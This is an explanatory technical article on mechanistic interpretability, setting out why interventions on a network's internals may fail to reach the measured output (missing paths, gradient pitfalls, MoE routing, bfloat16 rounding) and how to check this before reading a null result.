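# Checking that an intervention on a neural network's internals can affect the measured output

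## What a null result can mean, and the steps between an edit and a measurement

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks use their weights and intermediate values to produce outputs. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside a network, runs it again and compares the outputs. If the output differs, the changed part has some influence on it. If the output stays the same, researchers usually conclude that the part does not matter to the behaviour under study. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for people outside the field, states plainly that no change means the relevant information is elsewhere in the network.

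Another possible explanation for the null result is that the edit could not have changed the measurement. The part may already have held the value the researcher gave it, later calculations may not use it, or the measurement may be too coarse to show the difference. In any of these cases, the measurement would have stayed the same whether or not the part mattered.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) fine-tuned Mamba, a language model that carries a running state along its input, to track whether a string of bits had so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. A probe (a simple classifier that predicts a quantity from a network's internal values) could predict the answer. Deleting the direction that the probe used lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.02%. That direction carried no more of the variation in the model's internal values than a random one, so the deletion removed almost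 nothing, and the small drop was poor evidence for the usual conclusion that the model doesn't need the direction. When Jiang deleted a larger set of directions, found by fitting one probe after another, the same model lost almost all of its ability to do the task.

The site of an intervention is the place in the network where the researcher makes it, and the metric is the number the researcher computes from the output to judge the intervention's effect. A null result means that the metric did not detectably change after the intervention. An intervention reaches the metric if a change of the permitted kind and size at the site can alter the metric on the test inputs. A reach check is any calculation or trial run that tests for this before anyone interprets a null result.

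### The parts of a network and the ways to edit them

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, and usually puts each result through a simple nonlinear function. Each entry in the resulting list is a unit, or neuron. A unit's pre-activation is the number that goes into the nonlinear function, and its activation is the number that comes out. The examples below use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations differ from input to input.

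Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens and keeps one vector per token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer, with some normalisation left out, as

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

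The attention term is a sum over several attention heads, each of which moves information between token positions. The MLP is a small network of units that processes each position separately. Because each component only adds its output to the residual stream, an edit to a head in the tenth layer changes the input to later layers and leaves the first nine unchanged. Finally, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and converts the logits into probabilities.

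A common metric is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use it to score patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. Their procedure takes three runs. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" while the researcher saves its activations, and then processes "The Colosseum is in". The last run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation swapped for its saved Eiffel Tower value. With LD for the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", the effect of the patch is

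$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{Colosseum}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{Eiffel}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{Colosseum}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the Paris answer. A null result is a score near 0.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its mean over some reference inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and not inherently neutral. Zero ablation also has no effect on a unit whose activation is already zero, and mean ablation has no effect on a unit whose activation never varies.

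Researchers can also edit the weights themselves, and such an edit applies to every input and every token position. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes activation patching, which locates where information takes effect during a run, from replacing weights, which gives evidence about which parameters the information comes from.

Some of the checks use the gradient of the metric, which measures how fast the metric changes with each activation or weight at the site. For several outputs, the matrix of these first derivatives is the Jacobian, $J$. A small edit $\delta$ changes the outputs by roughly $J\delta$. The null space of $J$ is the set of directions that $J$ maps to zero, so a small edit along any of them leaves the outputs unchanged to first order.

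### The links between an edit and the metric

Five things have to happen before an edit can show up in the metric.

1. The network that runs contains the edit.
2. Some calculation on the test inputs reads the edited value.
3. An activation changes as a result.
4. Later layers pass the change on to the output.
5. The metric registers the change in the output.

One broken link is enough to give a null result, and all five break in published work.

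A small edit to a weight can be lost in storage, because computers hold weights at limited precision and rounding can return the edited weight to its old value. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) studied a training set-up that keeps one precise copy of the weights and sends a coarsely rounded copy to the model that generates text. For the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4 to 0.5% of the weights in the rounded copy changed at each training step. An activation edit has no such rounding threshold, but the code still has to change the value the researcher intends. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes existing code for switching off one attention head in GPT-2. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention module's output, but a final matrix had already mixed the heads together by that point. The slice therefore didn't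 correspond to any single head, and the code did not remove the intended one.

Whether later computation uses an edited value depends on the network's connections and on the test inputs. For example, changing a weight has no effect if it multiplies an activation of zero on every test input. An edit also cannot affect anything computed earlier in the same forward pass, whatever the input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports an experiment that clamped a set of components and measured how far various internal directions moved. Some of those directions were too early in the network for any clamped component to affect them, and they moved by exactly zero. The paper attributes this to "layerwise causality rather than a finding". The zeros are still a useful check, since any other value would have revealed a bug.

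An edit can also have little effect because it sets an activation to roughly the value it already had. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained a small model in which an attention head must sometimes contribute nothing. The model learned to do this by directing the head's attention to a sink, a position whose value vector is close to zero. Zeroing that vector only moved the model's mean squared error from 0.01869 to 0.01867, because the vector was already almost zero. This result doesn't show that the sink's value is irrelevant, since the head relies on that value being small to contribute nothing.

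Further along, the change can disappear because later layers do not use it or because another component compensates for it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate compensation with an OR gate, where component C is on if either A or B is on. When both are on, patching only one of them to turn it off leaves C on. Each patch therefore gives a null result, even though the circuit consists of exactly these components. Real models contain backup heads that behave similarly, but their compensation tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup restores about 70% of the lost contribution, which leaves a weaker but usually visible effect.

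Redundancy also makes different interventions give conflicting results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified single-block model, that the effects of patching in a component and ablating it depend on generally unrelated quantities. If several components each carry enough signal to flip the answer, patching in any one of them flips it, but ablating any one of them makes it look dispensable. A null result from one kind of edit therefore does not reliably predict the result of the other.

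The metric can hide a change that reached the output. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives the example of greedy decoding, where a language model always emits the token with the highest logit. An edit may shift every logit, but if the top token stays the same at each step, the text is identical and the measured effect is exactly zero. Accuracy can miss changes for the same reason. Probabilities are more sensitive, but Zhang and Nanda found that they can miss components that hurt performance, because a probability already close to zero can barely fall further. They recommend using the logit difference instead.

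### A network with three units

A network small enough to work out by hand shows two of these failures side by side. It has three ReLU units, A, B and C. On the one test input their pre-activations are 3, −1 and 2, their outgoing weights are 0, 2 and 1.5, and the metric is the weighted sum of their activations:

$$m = 0\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3) + 2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) + 1.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2) = 0 + 0 + 3 = 3.$$

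Now set each unit's activation to zero in turn.

| Unit | Pre-activation | Activation | Outgoing weight | Metric after zeroing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |

Zeroing A or B gives the same null result, but for different reasons. Zeroing A changes its activation from 3 to 0, but its outgoing weight is zero, so the metric doesn't change. Zeroing B replaces 0 with 0, so it has no effect even though the metric is more sensitive to B's activation than to C's (the weight is 2 against 1.5).

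The derivatives show the same thing. The gradient of the metric with respect to the three activations is (0, 2, 1.5). Its null space contains every edit to A's activation alone. It also contains some joint edits to B and C. For example, raising B's activation by 0.75 and lowering C's by 1 changes the metric by 1.5 in opposite directions, so the changes cancel. With respect to the pre-activations, the gradient is (0, 0, 1.5). B's entry is zero because ReLU is flat at −1, so a small change to B's pre-activation leaves its activation at zero. With respect to the outgoing weights, the gradient is (3, 0, 2). So an edit to A's activation has no reach, while changing A's outgoing weight from 0 to 1 would double the metric. Reach is therefore a property of an edit at a site, on given inputs and for a given metric, rather than of a unit alone.

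This metric does not depend on A's activation on any input, but the weight of zero already shows that, so the null result from ablating A adds nothing. The metric does depend on B's activation, despite the null result. Zeroing B would change the metric by 2 on an input that gave B a pre-activation of 1, and other edits to B can change the metric even on the original input.

### What a failed check rules out, and what a passed one leaves open

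If an intervention fails a reach check, its null result is uninformative, because the metric would have stayed the same whether or not the model relies on the site. Passing the check only makes a null result worth interpreting. Eftekharizadeh takes a negative result to support only "not established" for the intervention actually tried, and treats a passed control as necessary but not sufficient for a positive claim.

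Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) report a null result in *Readable but Not Controllable*. They steered neurons whose activity predicts false answers to medical questions, and this did not beat the controls by a significant margin in any of 16 pairings of model and dataset, though some pairings had too few examples to reveal much. They argue that their edits were not simply too weak, because the rate of correct answers stayed flat as they increased the strength. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an edit that could not affect the output would also leave the rate flat at every strength. Their better evidence is that steering did move the output slightly, by 0.012 for the selected neurons and 0.008 for random ones.

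*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a fitted direction from the residual stream at every layer to see whether a model's answers would stop derailing, and ran a random direction through the same procedure as a control. The answers still derailed under the control, but the wording of 42 out of 50 completions changed, so the code was clearly affecting the output. Changed wording alone would not prove that the metric, a label on each answer, could change. Removing the fitted direction did change labels, which shows that it could.

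Passing a check shows that editing the site can move the metric, but not that the model uses the site when nobody is editing it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites earlier work on distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that swapping activations along it shifts the output as intended. In that work, the method found causal effects at every stage of the model's training, even at initialisation, when the model had learned nothing it could be using. *Whose Effect Is It?* therefore recommends comparing the learned effect with that of swapping the entire state at the same site, which requires no training. If the full swap has no effect above zero, the paper advises against treating the learned effect as a sign of use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a different baseline, the effect of an arbitrary perturbation of equal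 size at the same place.

Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Briefly silencing the region disrupts singing immediately, whereas the birds recover from the deficit caused by permanently destroying it. The brief silencing clearly affected singing, but part of the measured effect came from the shock to downstream circuits.

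## Checking that a path leads from the edited site to the measurement

The easiest reach check is to see whether the metric's calculation uses the edited value at all. A forward pass is a series of operations, each of which computes a new value from earlier ones. A path leads from the site to the metric if the edited value goes into one operation, the result goes into another, and so on until the metric comes out. Without such a path, no edit at the site can change the metric, however large the edit is. Researchers can often find out whether a path exists by reading the model's code.

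An effect of exactly zero on every test input is a good reason to check whether a path leads from the edited site to the measurement. An edit that reaches the output usually changes at least the last decimal places of some logit. If no logit changes, either there is no path or the edit's effect disappeared before reaching the logits.

### Sites with no path to the metric

Only attention moves information between token positions, and the logits for the next token come from the last position. An edit to the residual stream at an earlier position can therefore affect those logits only through attention in a later layer. Suppose a researcher patches the last layer's output at the words "Eiffel Tower" and measures the logits after "is in". The effect will be exactly zero because no attention remains, even if the model got its answer from those words through attention in earlier layers. Patching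 the last layer's MLP output at those words also has no effect, since that output enters the residual stream only after the layer's attention has run. In some models, certain layers attend only to nearby tokens, so an edit far from the last position may be unable to affect the logits even if it is made before the last layer.

An edit can also come too late to reach the measurement. When a language model generates text, it usually caches its keys and values, the vectors attention uses to read earlier tokens, to avoid recomputing them. If a researcher edits an earlier token's activations after these vectors are cached, later tokens still read the old ones. A weight edit halfway through generation affects the new tokens but not the cached vectors. In both cases, clearing the cache and rerunning the prompt with the edit in place restores the path.

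Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models replace the MLP in some layers with many small networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *RARE* (2026) writes the output of such a layer as

$$\mathrm{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in S} p_e\, f_e(h), \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}(p, k),$$

where $f_e(h)$ is the output of expert $e$, $p_e$ is the router's weight for it, and $S$ contains the $k$ experts with the largest weights. An expert outside $S$ does not appear in the sum, so no edit inside it can affect that token. This rules out most experts most of the time. The two models that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, studied, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4, select eight experts per layer from pools of 256 and 128. For any one token, about 97% and 94% of these experts have no path to the output.

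The router selects different experts for different tokens, so a researcher who edits an expert's weights should count how often the router picks that expert on the test inputs, and at which positions. If the router never picks it, other inputs may help. *RouterInterp* (2026) estimates which input features decide whether the router selects an expert, and collects examples in which the feature and the expert are active together. Selection makes an effect on the output possible but doesn't guarantee one, so counting selections can't replace running the ablation. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested whether routing statistics predict which expert ablations change the behaviour of three MoE models at individual tokens. After correction for multiple tests, none of the standard statistics predicted this significantly at any tested layer. A more direct measure that conditioned on individual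 tokens gave one significant result, in one late layer of one model.

An embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up only the rows for tokens in its input. Editing the row for "Rome" does nothing if "Rome" never occurs in the prompts or the text the model generates. Models with tied embeddings are an exception, because they use the same matrix again to compute the logits. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the smaller Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models tie their embeddings, while the Pythia models do not. In a tied model, editing the "Rome" row changes the logit of "Rome" on every prompt. It also changes the probability of every other token, because the probabilities add up to one. But it can't change the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "London" if no input contains "Rome".

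Finally, a researcher may edit a tensor (array of numbers) that the program records but does not use to compute the output. This often happens with attention. The slow, "eager" version of the code computes the full table of attention weights and then uses it to mix the value vectors. Faster versions merge these steps and never store the table. If a program runs a faster version and computes the table separately for inspection, editing that table does not change the output. The experiments in *Whose Effect Is It?* use eager attention throughout, including when they freeze attention weights at their values from another run.

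### Missing gradients and zero gradients

Software for training neural networks can do much of this search automatically. It records each operation during the forward pass, then follows the record backwards from the output to compute a gradient. If a researcher asks for the gradient of the metric with respect to a tensor and the record contains no path between them, PyTorch's *torch.autograd.grad* raises an error by default. With `allow_unused=True`, it returns `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* explains that TensorFlow also returns `None` when a target is not connected to its source.

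The derivative in such a case is mathematically zero, and both libraries have an option to return zeros instead of `None`. This option is best left off for a reach check, because a computed zero means only that the metric is flat at the current values, while a missing gradient means that the recorded calculation does not use the tensor. Changing an unused tensor by any amount does nothing unless the change acts through some step outside the record.

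In the three-unit network, the software would compute zero for both A's activation and B's pre-activation. However, a large enough edit to B's pre-activation can change the metric, while no edit to A's activation can.

But a site with no path often produces a zero too, because the software records operations on whole tensors. The residual stream after the last layer is usually one tensor holding every position. The last position feeds the logits, so the tensor as a whole has a path, and the earlier positions get zeros. The table gives the usual results for the cases above.

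| Edited site | Usual gradient | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's output at an earlier position | Zeros | The same tensor holds the last position |
| Edited copy of an activation, made after the model saved its keys and values | Missing | Later tokens read the saved vectors |
| Unselected expert with its own weight tensors | Missing | The forward pass skips these tensors |
| Unselected expert in a tensor shared by all experts | Zeros | Other experts in the tensor are in use |
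| Embedding row of an absent token, untied | Zeros | Other rows are in use |
| Attention table computed only for inspection | Missing | The output comes from other code |

A missing gradient is good evidence that there is no path, but a zero gradient can occur with or without one. To tell which, the researcher has to look at the architecture, or at which experts and tokens the inputs use.

Asking for the gradient of one slice doesn't get around this. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Example for One of the differentiated Tensors appears to not have been*, a user computed the sum of $2a$ for a list $a$ of ten numbers and then asked for the gradient with respect to `a[0]`. PyTorch reported that the calculation had not used it. The report was correct, because writing `a[0]` had created a new tensor after the sum was finished, but it was misleading, because the sum does depend on the first number in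 $a$. The gradient with respect to the whole of $a$ exists, and each of its entries is 2.

If the software recorded how the model computed its cached keys and values, the gradient with respect to the original activation can be far from zero. That gradient describes the effect of an edit made before the model cached them, so it gives false reassurance about an edit made afterwards. A researcher should therefore compute the gradient with respect to the edited tensor itself, in the run that contains the edit.

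The result also holds only for the inputs in that run, and a path on one prompt doesn't guarantee a path on a different one. In another forum thread, *Autograd.grad get None for some variable occassionally*, a user found that the same four layers had missing gradients on some data items and ordinary gradients on others.

### When a missing gradient is a false alarm

Gradients can also be missing when the site does affect the metric, because the record is incomplete. Interpretability code often switches recording off to save memory. PyTorch's ways of doing this include a no-grad mode for blocks of code and a setting on individual tensors. Detaching a tensor, which keeps its numbers but drops their history, also breaks the record at that point. According to TensorFlow, so does calculating a step in another library such as NumPy, even if the result returns to TensorFlow immediately. A simple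 control is to request the gradient at a site that must affect the metric, such as the last layer's output at the measured position. If that gradient is missing too, the problem is in the recording.

Stored values cause a subtler problem because the record omits the operations that produced them. In one of TensorFlow's examples, a program adds a variable $x_0$ to a stored variable $x_1$ and then computes $y = x_1^2$. The record begins with the current value of $x_1$, so the gradient of $y$ with respect to $x_0$ is missing. This is correct if you change $x_0$ after the addition, but wrong if you change it beforehand and run the program again, because $y$ will then be different.

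Other false alarms come from steps that have no useful derivative, such as choosing a token. The chosen token is an integer, whether the model takes the one with the highest logit or samples one, so no gradient passes through it. An edit that changes the choice can still change all of the text that follows. If the metric is computed from generated text, every weight in the model can appear to have no path to the metric. The usual remedy is to take the gradient of the logits instead, and then to check separately whether a change in the logits could alter the text.

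Conditionals in the code behave the same way. In another TensorFlow example, a program returns $v_0$ if $x$ is positive and $v_1^2$ otherwise. With $x = 1$, the gradient for $v_1$ is correctly missing because the program never used $v_1$. But the gradient for $x$ is missing on every input, even though $x$ determines which value the program returns.

An MoE router makes decisions of this kind in every routed layer. Gradients flow through the weights $p_e$ of the selected experts but not through the choice of $S$. If the model normalises the weights over the selected experts only, a small change in the router's score for an unselected expert leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero. A change large enough to bring that expert into $S$ makes the output jump.

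Xu and colleagues measured how much such jumps matter. They replaced experts in up to three layers at the final position of multiple-choice questions, and compared the change in a logit difference with a prediction from first and second derivatives. The average error was 0.0553 logits on Qwen3.6 and 0.1215 on Gemma4. When they forced the later layers to keep their original experts, the errors fell to 0.000249 and 0.001385. When the experts were free to change, taking derivatives at twenty points along the edit instead of five barely reduced the error. Almost all of the error therefore came from changes of expert in later layers, which derivatives don't capture. But the effects kept over 90% of their average size when the experts were fixed, so most of the influence in these experiments followed paths that gradients do capture. A gradient that misses the switches would therefore rarely have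 led someone to conclude that these edits had no effect.

Researchers can also block the path through the router. *RARE* does this by removing the part of an edit that changes the router's scores. The remaining edit $\delta$ satisfies $R\delta = 0$, where $R$ is the router's weight matrix. The layer then selects the same experts as before, so any effect has to come through the experts or the rest of the residual stream.

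### Replacing a complete cut

Gradients show whether the software recorded a path, but not whether the researcher's patching code writes to the right place. Tanyel and Ayvaz's *Whose Effect Is It?* gives a result that can be used to test the patching code, because the correct answer is known in advance.

The test needs two inputs, a base input $x_b$ and a source input $x_s$. Let $z(x)$ be the logit difference between the source's answer and the base's. The total effect of swapping the whole input is

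$$T = z(x_s) - z(x_b).$$

A cut is a set $C$ of internal states that determines the output, given what both runs share, such as the weights and the attention mask. Tanyel and Ayvaz call two kinds of cut complete. One is the residual stream at all positions of one layer. The other is the readout, the last layer's output at the last position, from which the model computes the logits.

Patching a complete cut changes $z$ by exactly $T$. To see why, write $h_C(x)$ for the states at the cut on input $x$, and $c$ for what the runs share. By the definition of a cut, there is some function $F$ with

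$$z(x) = F(h_C(x),\, c).$$

The patched run starts from the base input but has the source's states at the cut, so its output is $F(h_C(x_s), c) = z(x_s)$. The effect of the patch is therefore $z(x_s) - z(x_b) = T$.

The proof uses no approximation and assumes nothing about what the network has learned. The test checks whether the code replaced the live states at that layer. Passing it reveals nothing about how the model works, because the result follows almost directly from the definition. If the patch has no effect, the researcher may have edited a copy of the states or made the edit too late. If it has an effect other than $T$, the states may have come from the wrong layer or position. For example, the last entry in Hugging Face's list of hidden states already includes the model's final normalisation, so copying it into the readout would normalise it twice and generally give an effect different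 from $T$.

The two inputs must give clearly different outputs, because if $T$ is close to zero, code that does nothing also passes. For a patch of a whole layer, the inputs must also have the same number of tokens, in matching positions and with the same padding. In CausalGym, a benchmark of sentence pairs, differences in length shifted the token to be patched in 62 to 66% of the pairs on gender agreement, depending on the model's tokeniser. Patching only the readout avoids this problem, because the readout is a single position, but it tests only the end of the path. The identity for a whole layer also fails if some later layer reads directly from an earlier one, bypassing the patched states.

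Most experiments patch only some of the positions in a layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such a site a partial cut if the output also depends on the other positions. Those positions keep their states from the base input, so the patched run mixes states in a way that neither input would produce alone. Its effect therefore need not equal $T$.

For example, let $u$ be the state at an important word and $v$ the state at a later position that has copied it, and let the metric be $3u - v$. Both states are 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input, so $T = 2$. Patching both gives 2. Patching $u$ alone gives 3, or 150% of $T$, because $v$ stays at 0 and subtracts nothing. If the metric were $2v$, patching $u$ alone would give 0, although patching both would still give 2.

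Real models go wrong in both directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the adjective and the verb in pairs of film reviews that differ only in those two words. In Pythia-410m, this restored 120.3% of $T$ at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, and the confidence intervals stayed above 100%. None of the other six models exceeded 100%. At the embeddings, where the sentences differ only at these two positions, the same patch is a complete cut and gives exactly 100% in every model. Patching one of the two words alone, at an early layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer. (Patching one direction within a state is different again, and can exceed $T$ even at a complete cut.)

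A partial cut therefore has no known answer to test the code against, but a complete cut in the same layer does. If patching every position gives $T$ and patching one position with the same code gives zero, the zero probably isn't caused by a failure to write to the layer. It then shows that swapping this position's state has no effect while the other positions keep their base values. The model may still have used that position's information in an earlier layer.

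## Checking that a weight edit survives rounding

Even if a weight can affect the metric, an edit to it can be lost to rounding when the program stores the new value. The risk is greatest for small edits to models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for language model weights.

### The rounding threshold

A bfloat16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its fraction. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) writes the size of an ordinary bfloat16 number as

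$$|w| = \left(1 + \frac{c}{128}\right) 2^e,$$

where $e$ is a whole number and $c$ runs from 0 to 127. Between one power of two and the next there are therefore 128 equal steps. The gap between $w$ and its neighbours is

$$g(w) = \frac{2^e}{128} = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}.$$

Programs usually convert a more precise number to bfloat16 by rounding it to the nearest bfloat16 value. If $w$ is a bfloat16 number and $|\delta| < g(w)/2$, then $w + \delta$ rounds back to $w$ and the edit has no effect.

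A weight of $w = 0.75$ has exponent −1, so the gap between adjacent representable values is $2^{-8}$, or about 0.0039, and half the gap is about 0.00195. Adding 0.0015 gives 0.7515, which rounds back to 0.75. Adding 0.0025 gives 0.7525, which rounds up to 0.7539. The second edit survives, but it changes the stored weight by 0.0039, 56% more than intended.

*Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) gives the exact condition for an edit to survive rounding, which has an exception at powers of two. Representable values just below a power of two are half as far apart as those just above it, so an increase from 1 has to exceed 0.0039 but a decrease only has to exceed 0.00195. An edit that lands exactly halfway between two representable values rounds to the one whose last fraction bit is zero.

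Half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values is always between $|w|/512$ and $|w|/256$. Multiplying a weight of any size by 1.001 therefore does nothing in bfloat16, while zeroing or doubling a nonzero weight always changes the stored value. Adding the same small amount to every weight in a matrix can change the small weights and leave the large ones unchanged. The same formula applies to other formats, with a different number of fraction bits in place of the 7. Float16 has 10, which makes half the gap eight times smaller, and float32 has 23.

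### How often small updates disappear

Most measurements of this effect come from training, where each step makes a small edit to nearly every weight. With Adam, the usual optimiser, a step typically moves a weight by the learning rate or less. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a step of that size can't change any bfloat16 weight larger than about 0.0005.

The reinforcement learning experiments on Qwen3-1.7B mentioned earlier used that learning rate, and very few of the rounded weights changed at each step. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* also measured how rounding affected accuracy on 64 logic puzzles. A single training step raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.84 when the model that generated the answers used float32 weights. With weights rounded to bfloat16, accuracy stayed at 0.19 across three successive steps. A researcher who evaluated only the rounded model would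 have missed the update's large effect.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) studied five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, about 99% of the bfloat16 weights did not change from one step to the next, although about 99% of all weights had nonzero gradients. An unchanged weight is therefore not evidence that the metric is insensitive to it.

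In both of these set-ups, rounding only delays the effect of small updates. Training adds every update to a float32 master copy of the weights and makes a fresh bfloat16 copy for each forward pass. Two updates of 0.0015 raise a master weight from 0.75 to 0.753, which rounds to 0.7539. On Qwen3-1.7B, the rounded copy lagged behind the master by 50 to 150 steps. The size of update needed to change the rounded copy also depends on the master's current value. A master weight of 0.7519 still rounds to 0.75, but adding 0.0001 takes it past the midpoint and moves the rounded copy to the next bfloat16 value, 0.7539.

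Without a float32 master copy of the weights, the optimiser writes each update directly into bfloat16, and whatever rounds away is lost permanently. For example, adding 0.0015 to 0.75 a thousand times in bfloat16 leaves 0.75. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, studied this in SmolVLA and π0.5, two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Every 100 steps, he copied SmolVLA's trainable weights, let the optimiser take one step, and counted the weights that had not changed. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, between 79 and 99% of the weights were unchanged without a master copy, compared with at most 0.2% with one.

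Singh had also estimated the loss in advance from the sizes of the weights. An update as large as the learning rate would have left only 12% of them unchanged. The true share was so much higher because most updates were far smaller than the learning rate, so an estimate of this kind is no substitute for a count. The erased updates seem to have mattered, too. At $10^{-5}$, SmolVLA succeeded on 0.1% of simulated tasks when all its trainable weights were in bfloat16, and on 49.3% with the float32 copy. (The bfloat16 runs also kept the optimiser's own running averages in bfloat16, and Singh did not test the two changes separately, though a simulation suggested that the averages make little difference.)

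But even when rounding leaves most weights unchanged, the remaining changes can still matter. Shang (2026), in *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy*, continued training Pythia-410M while rounding its weight matrices to an 8-bit format with three fraction bits, far coarser than bfloat16. About 99.7% of the weights didn't change at each step, yet after 256 steps the model's loss on held-out text had fallen from 2.434 to about 2.421. Matched runs without rounding reached about 2.427.

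| Training run | Learning rate | Weights unchanged per step | Updates that round away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning | $10^{-6}$ | 99.5–99.6% | Accumulate in float32 |
| Five models, reinforcement learning | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | About 99% | Accumulate in float32 |
| SmolVLA, all trainable weights in bfloat16 | $10^{-4}$ | 79–99% | Lost |
| SmolVLA, all trainable weights in bfloat16 | $10^{-5}$ | 96–99.95% | Lost |
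| π0.5, the weights it keeps in bfloat16 | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 96.7–99.7% | Lost |
| Pythia-410M, 8-bit weights | Near $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 99.67–99.72% | Lost |

Rounding can erase a small one-off edit to a bfloat16 model, just as it can erase small updates in training without a float32 master copy. No later step will push the weight over the rounding threshold. A researcher who builds up an edit in small increments should sum them in float32 and round once at the end.

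### Deliberate edits that partly disappear

In weight-space programming, a language model writes code that changes another model's weights directly, without gradient-based training. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had GPT-6 Astra edit the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to improve its mathematics. The program computed each edit in float32, then rounded the result to bfloat16 when saving it. Three separate searches all ended up editing the same matrix, which has about 3.67 million entries.

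| Edit | Entries changed in float32 | Entries changed in the saved model | Share surviving | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column | 1,024 | 1,023 | 99.9% | 29.45 |
| Whole matrix, first rerun | 3,669,545 | 1,037,572 | 28% | 5.00 |
| Whole matrix, second rerun | 3,669,949 | 1,981,083 | 54% | 27.30 |

The threshold explains most of the difference between the top two rows. The column edit subtracted a vector of length 1 from one unit's outgoing weights, which subtracts the unit's activation times that vector from the layer's output. The vector has 1,024 entries, so a typical entry has a size of about 0.03. The first rerun spread a change of total size 0.1 over the whole matrix, so a typical weight changed by only about 0.00005. Rounding removes a change that small from any weight above about 0.016.

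The surviving share doesn't explain the gains, because the three edits also pointed in different directions, but it does affect what each experiment tested. Astra designed the first rerun's edit to largely preserve the scores of certain protected tokens, such as digits, by keeping the change to the layer's output at right angles to the directions that produce those scores. Rounding 3.67 million entries one by one may not preserve that angle.

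An edit can also change fewer entries than expected because some weights are already zero, and scaling or zeroing them leaves them at zero in any format. Comparing the number of entries changed in float32 with the number changed in the stored weights distinguishes this cause from rounding.

### Comparing the realised edit with the intended one

To check for rounding, the researcher measures the edit in the weights that the forward pass will actually use. The procedure has four steps.

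1. Save the edited model and reload it exactly as the experiment will load it.
2. Count the entries that differ from the original model, loaded the same way.
3. Subtract the original weights from the edited ones in float32, and compare this realised edit with the intended one in size and direction.
4. Recompute the predicted effect on the metric from the realised edit.

The reloading matters because conversions can happen at several points. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) studied language models with ternary weights, which take only three values up to a scale, and found that a single conversion to bfloat16 on export can undo most of the changes from fine-tuning at a low learning rate. Conversion can also happen after loading. Many programs hold weights in float32 but convert them to bfloat16 for the multiplications, so the saved file can contain an edit that the forward pass never uses. Miahi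 and Belilovsky's criterion covers this case: an edit $\delta$ to a weight $\theta$ can affect the next forward pass only if

$$\mathrm{cast}(\theta + \delta) \neq \mathrm{cast}(\theta),$$

where "cast" is the conversion to the format used for the computation. Reading the code may not reveal what that format is. Singh had concluded from the code that the default settings for SmolVLA were safe, and then found at runtime that 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights were in bfloat16.

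For the third step, let $\Delta$ be the intended edit and $\hat\Delta$ the realised one. Two numbers summarise the difference:

$$\text{size ratio} = \frac{\|\hat\Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\langle \hat\Delta, \Delta \rangle}{\|\hat\Delta\|\,\|\Delta\|}.$$

The ratio and the cosine are both 1 if the edit survived rounding intact. If no entry changed, the ratio is 0, the cosine is undefined, and a null result is uninformative.

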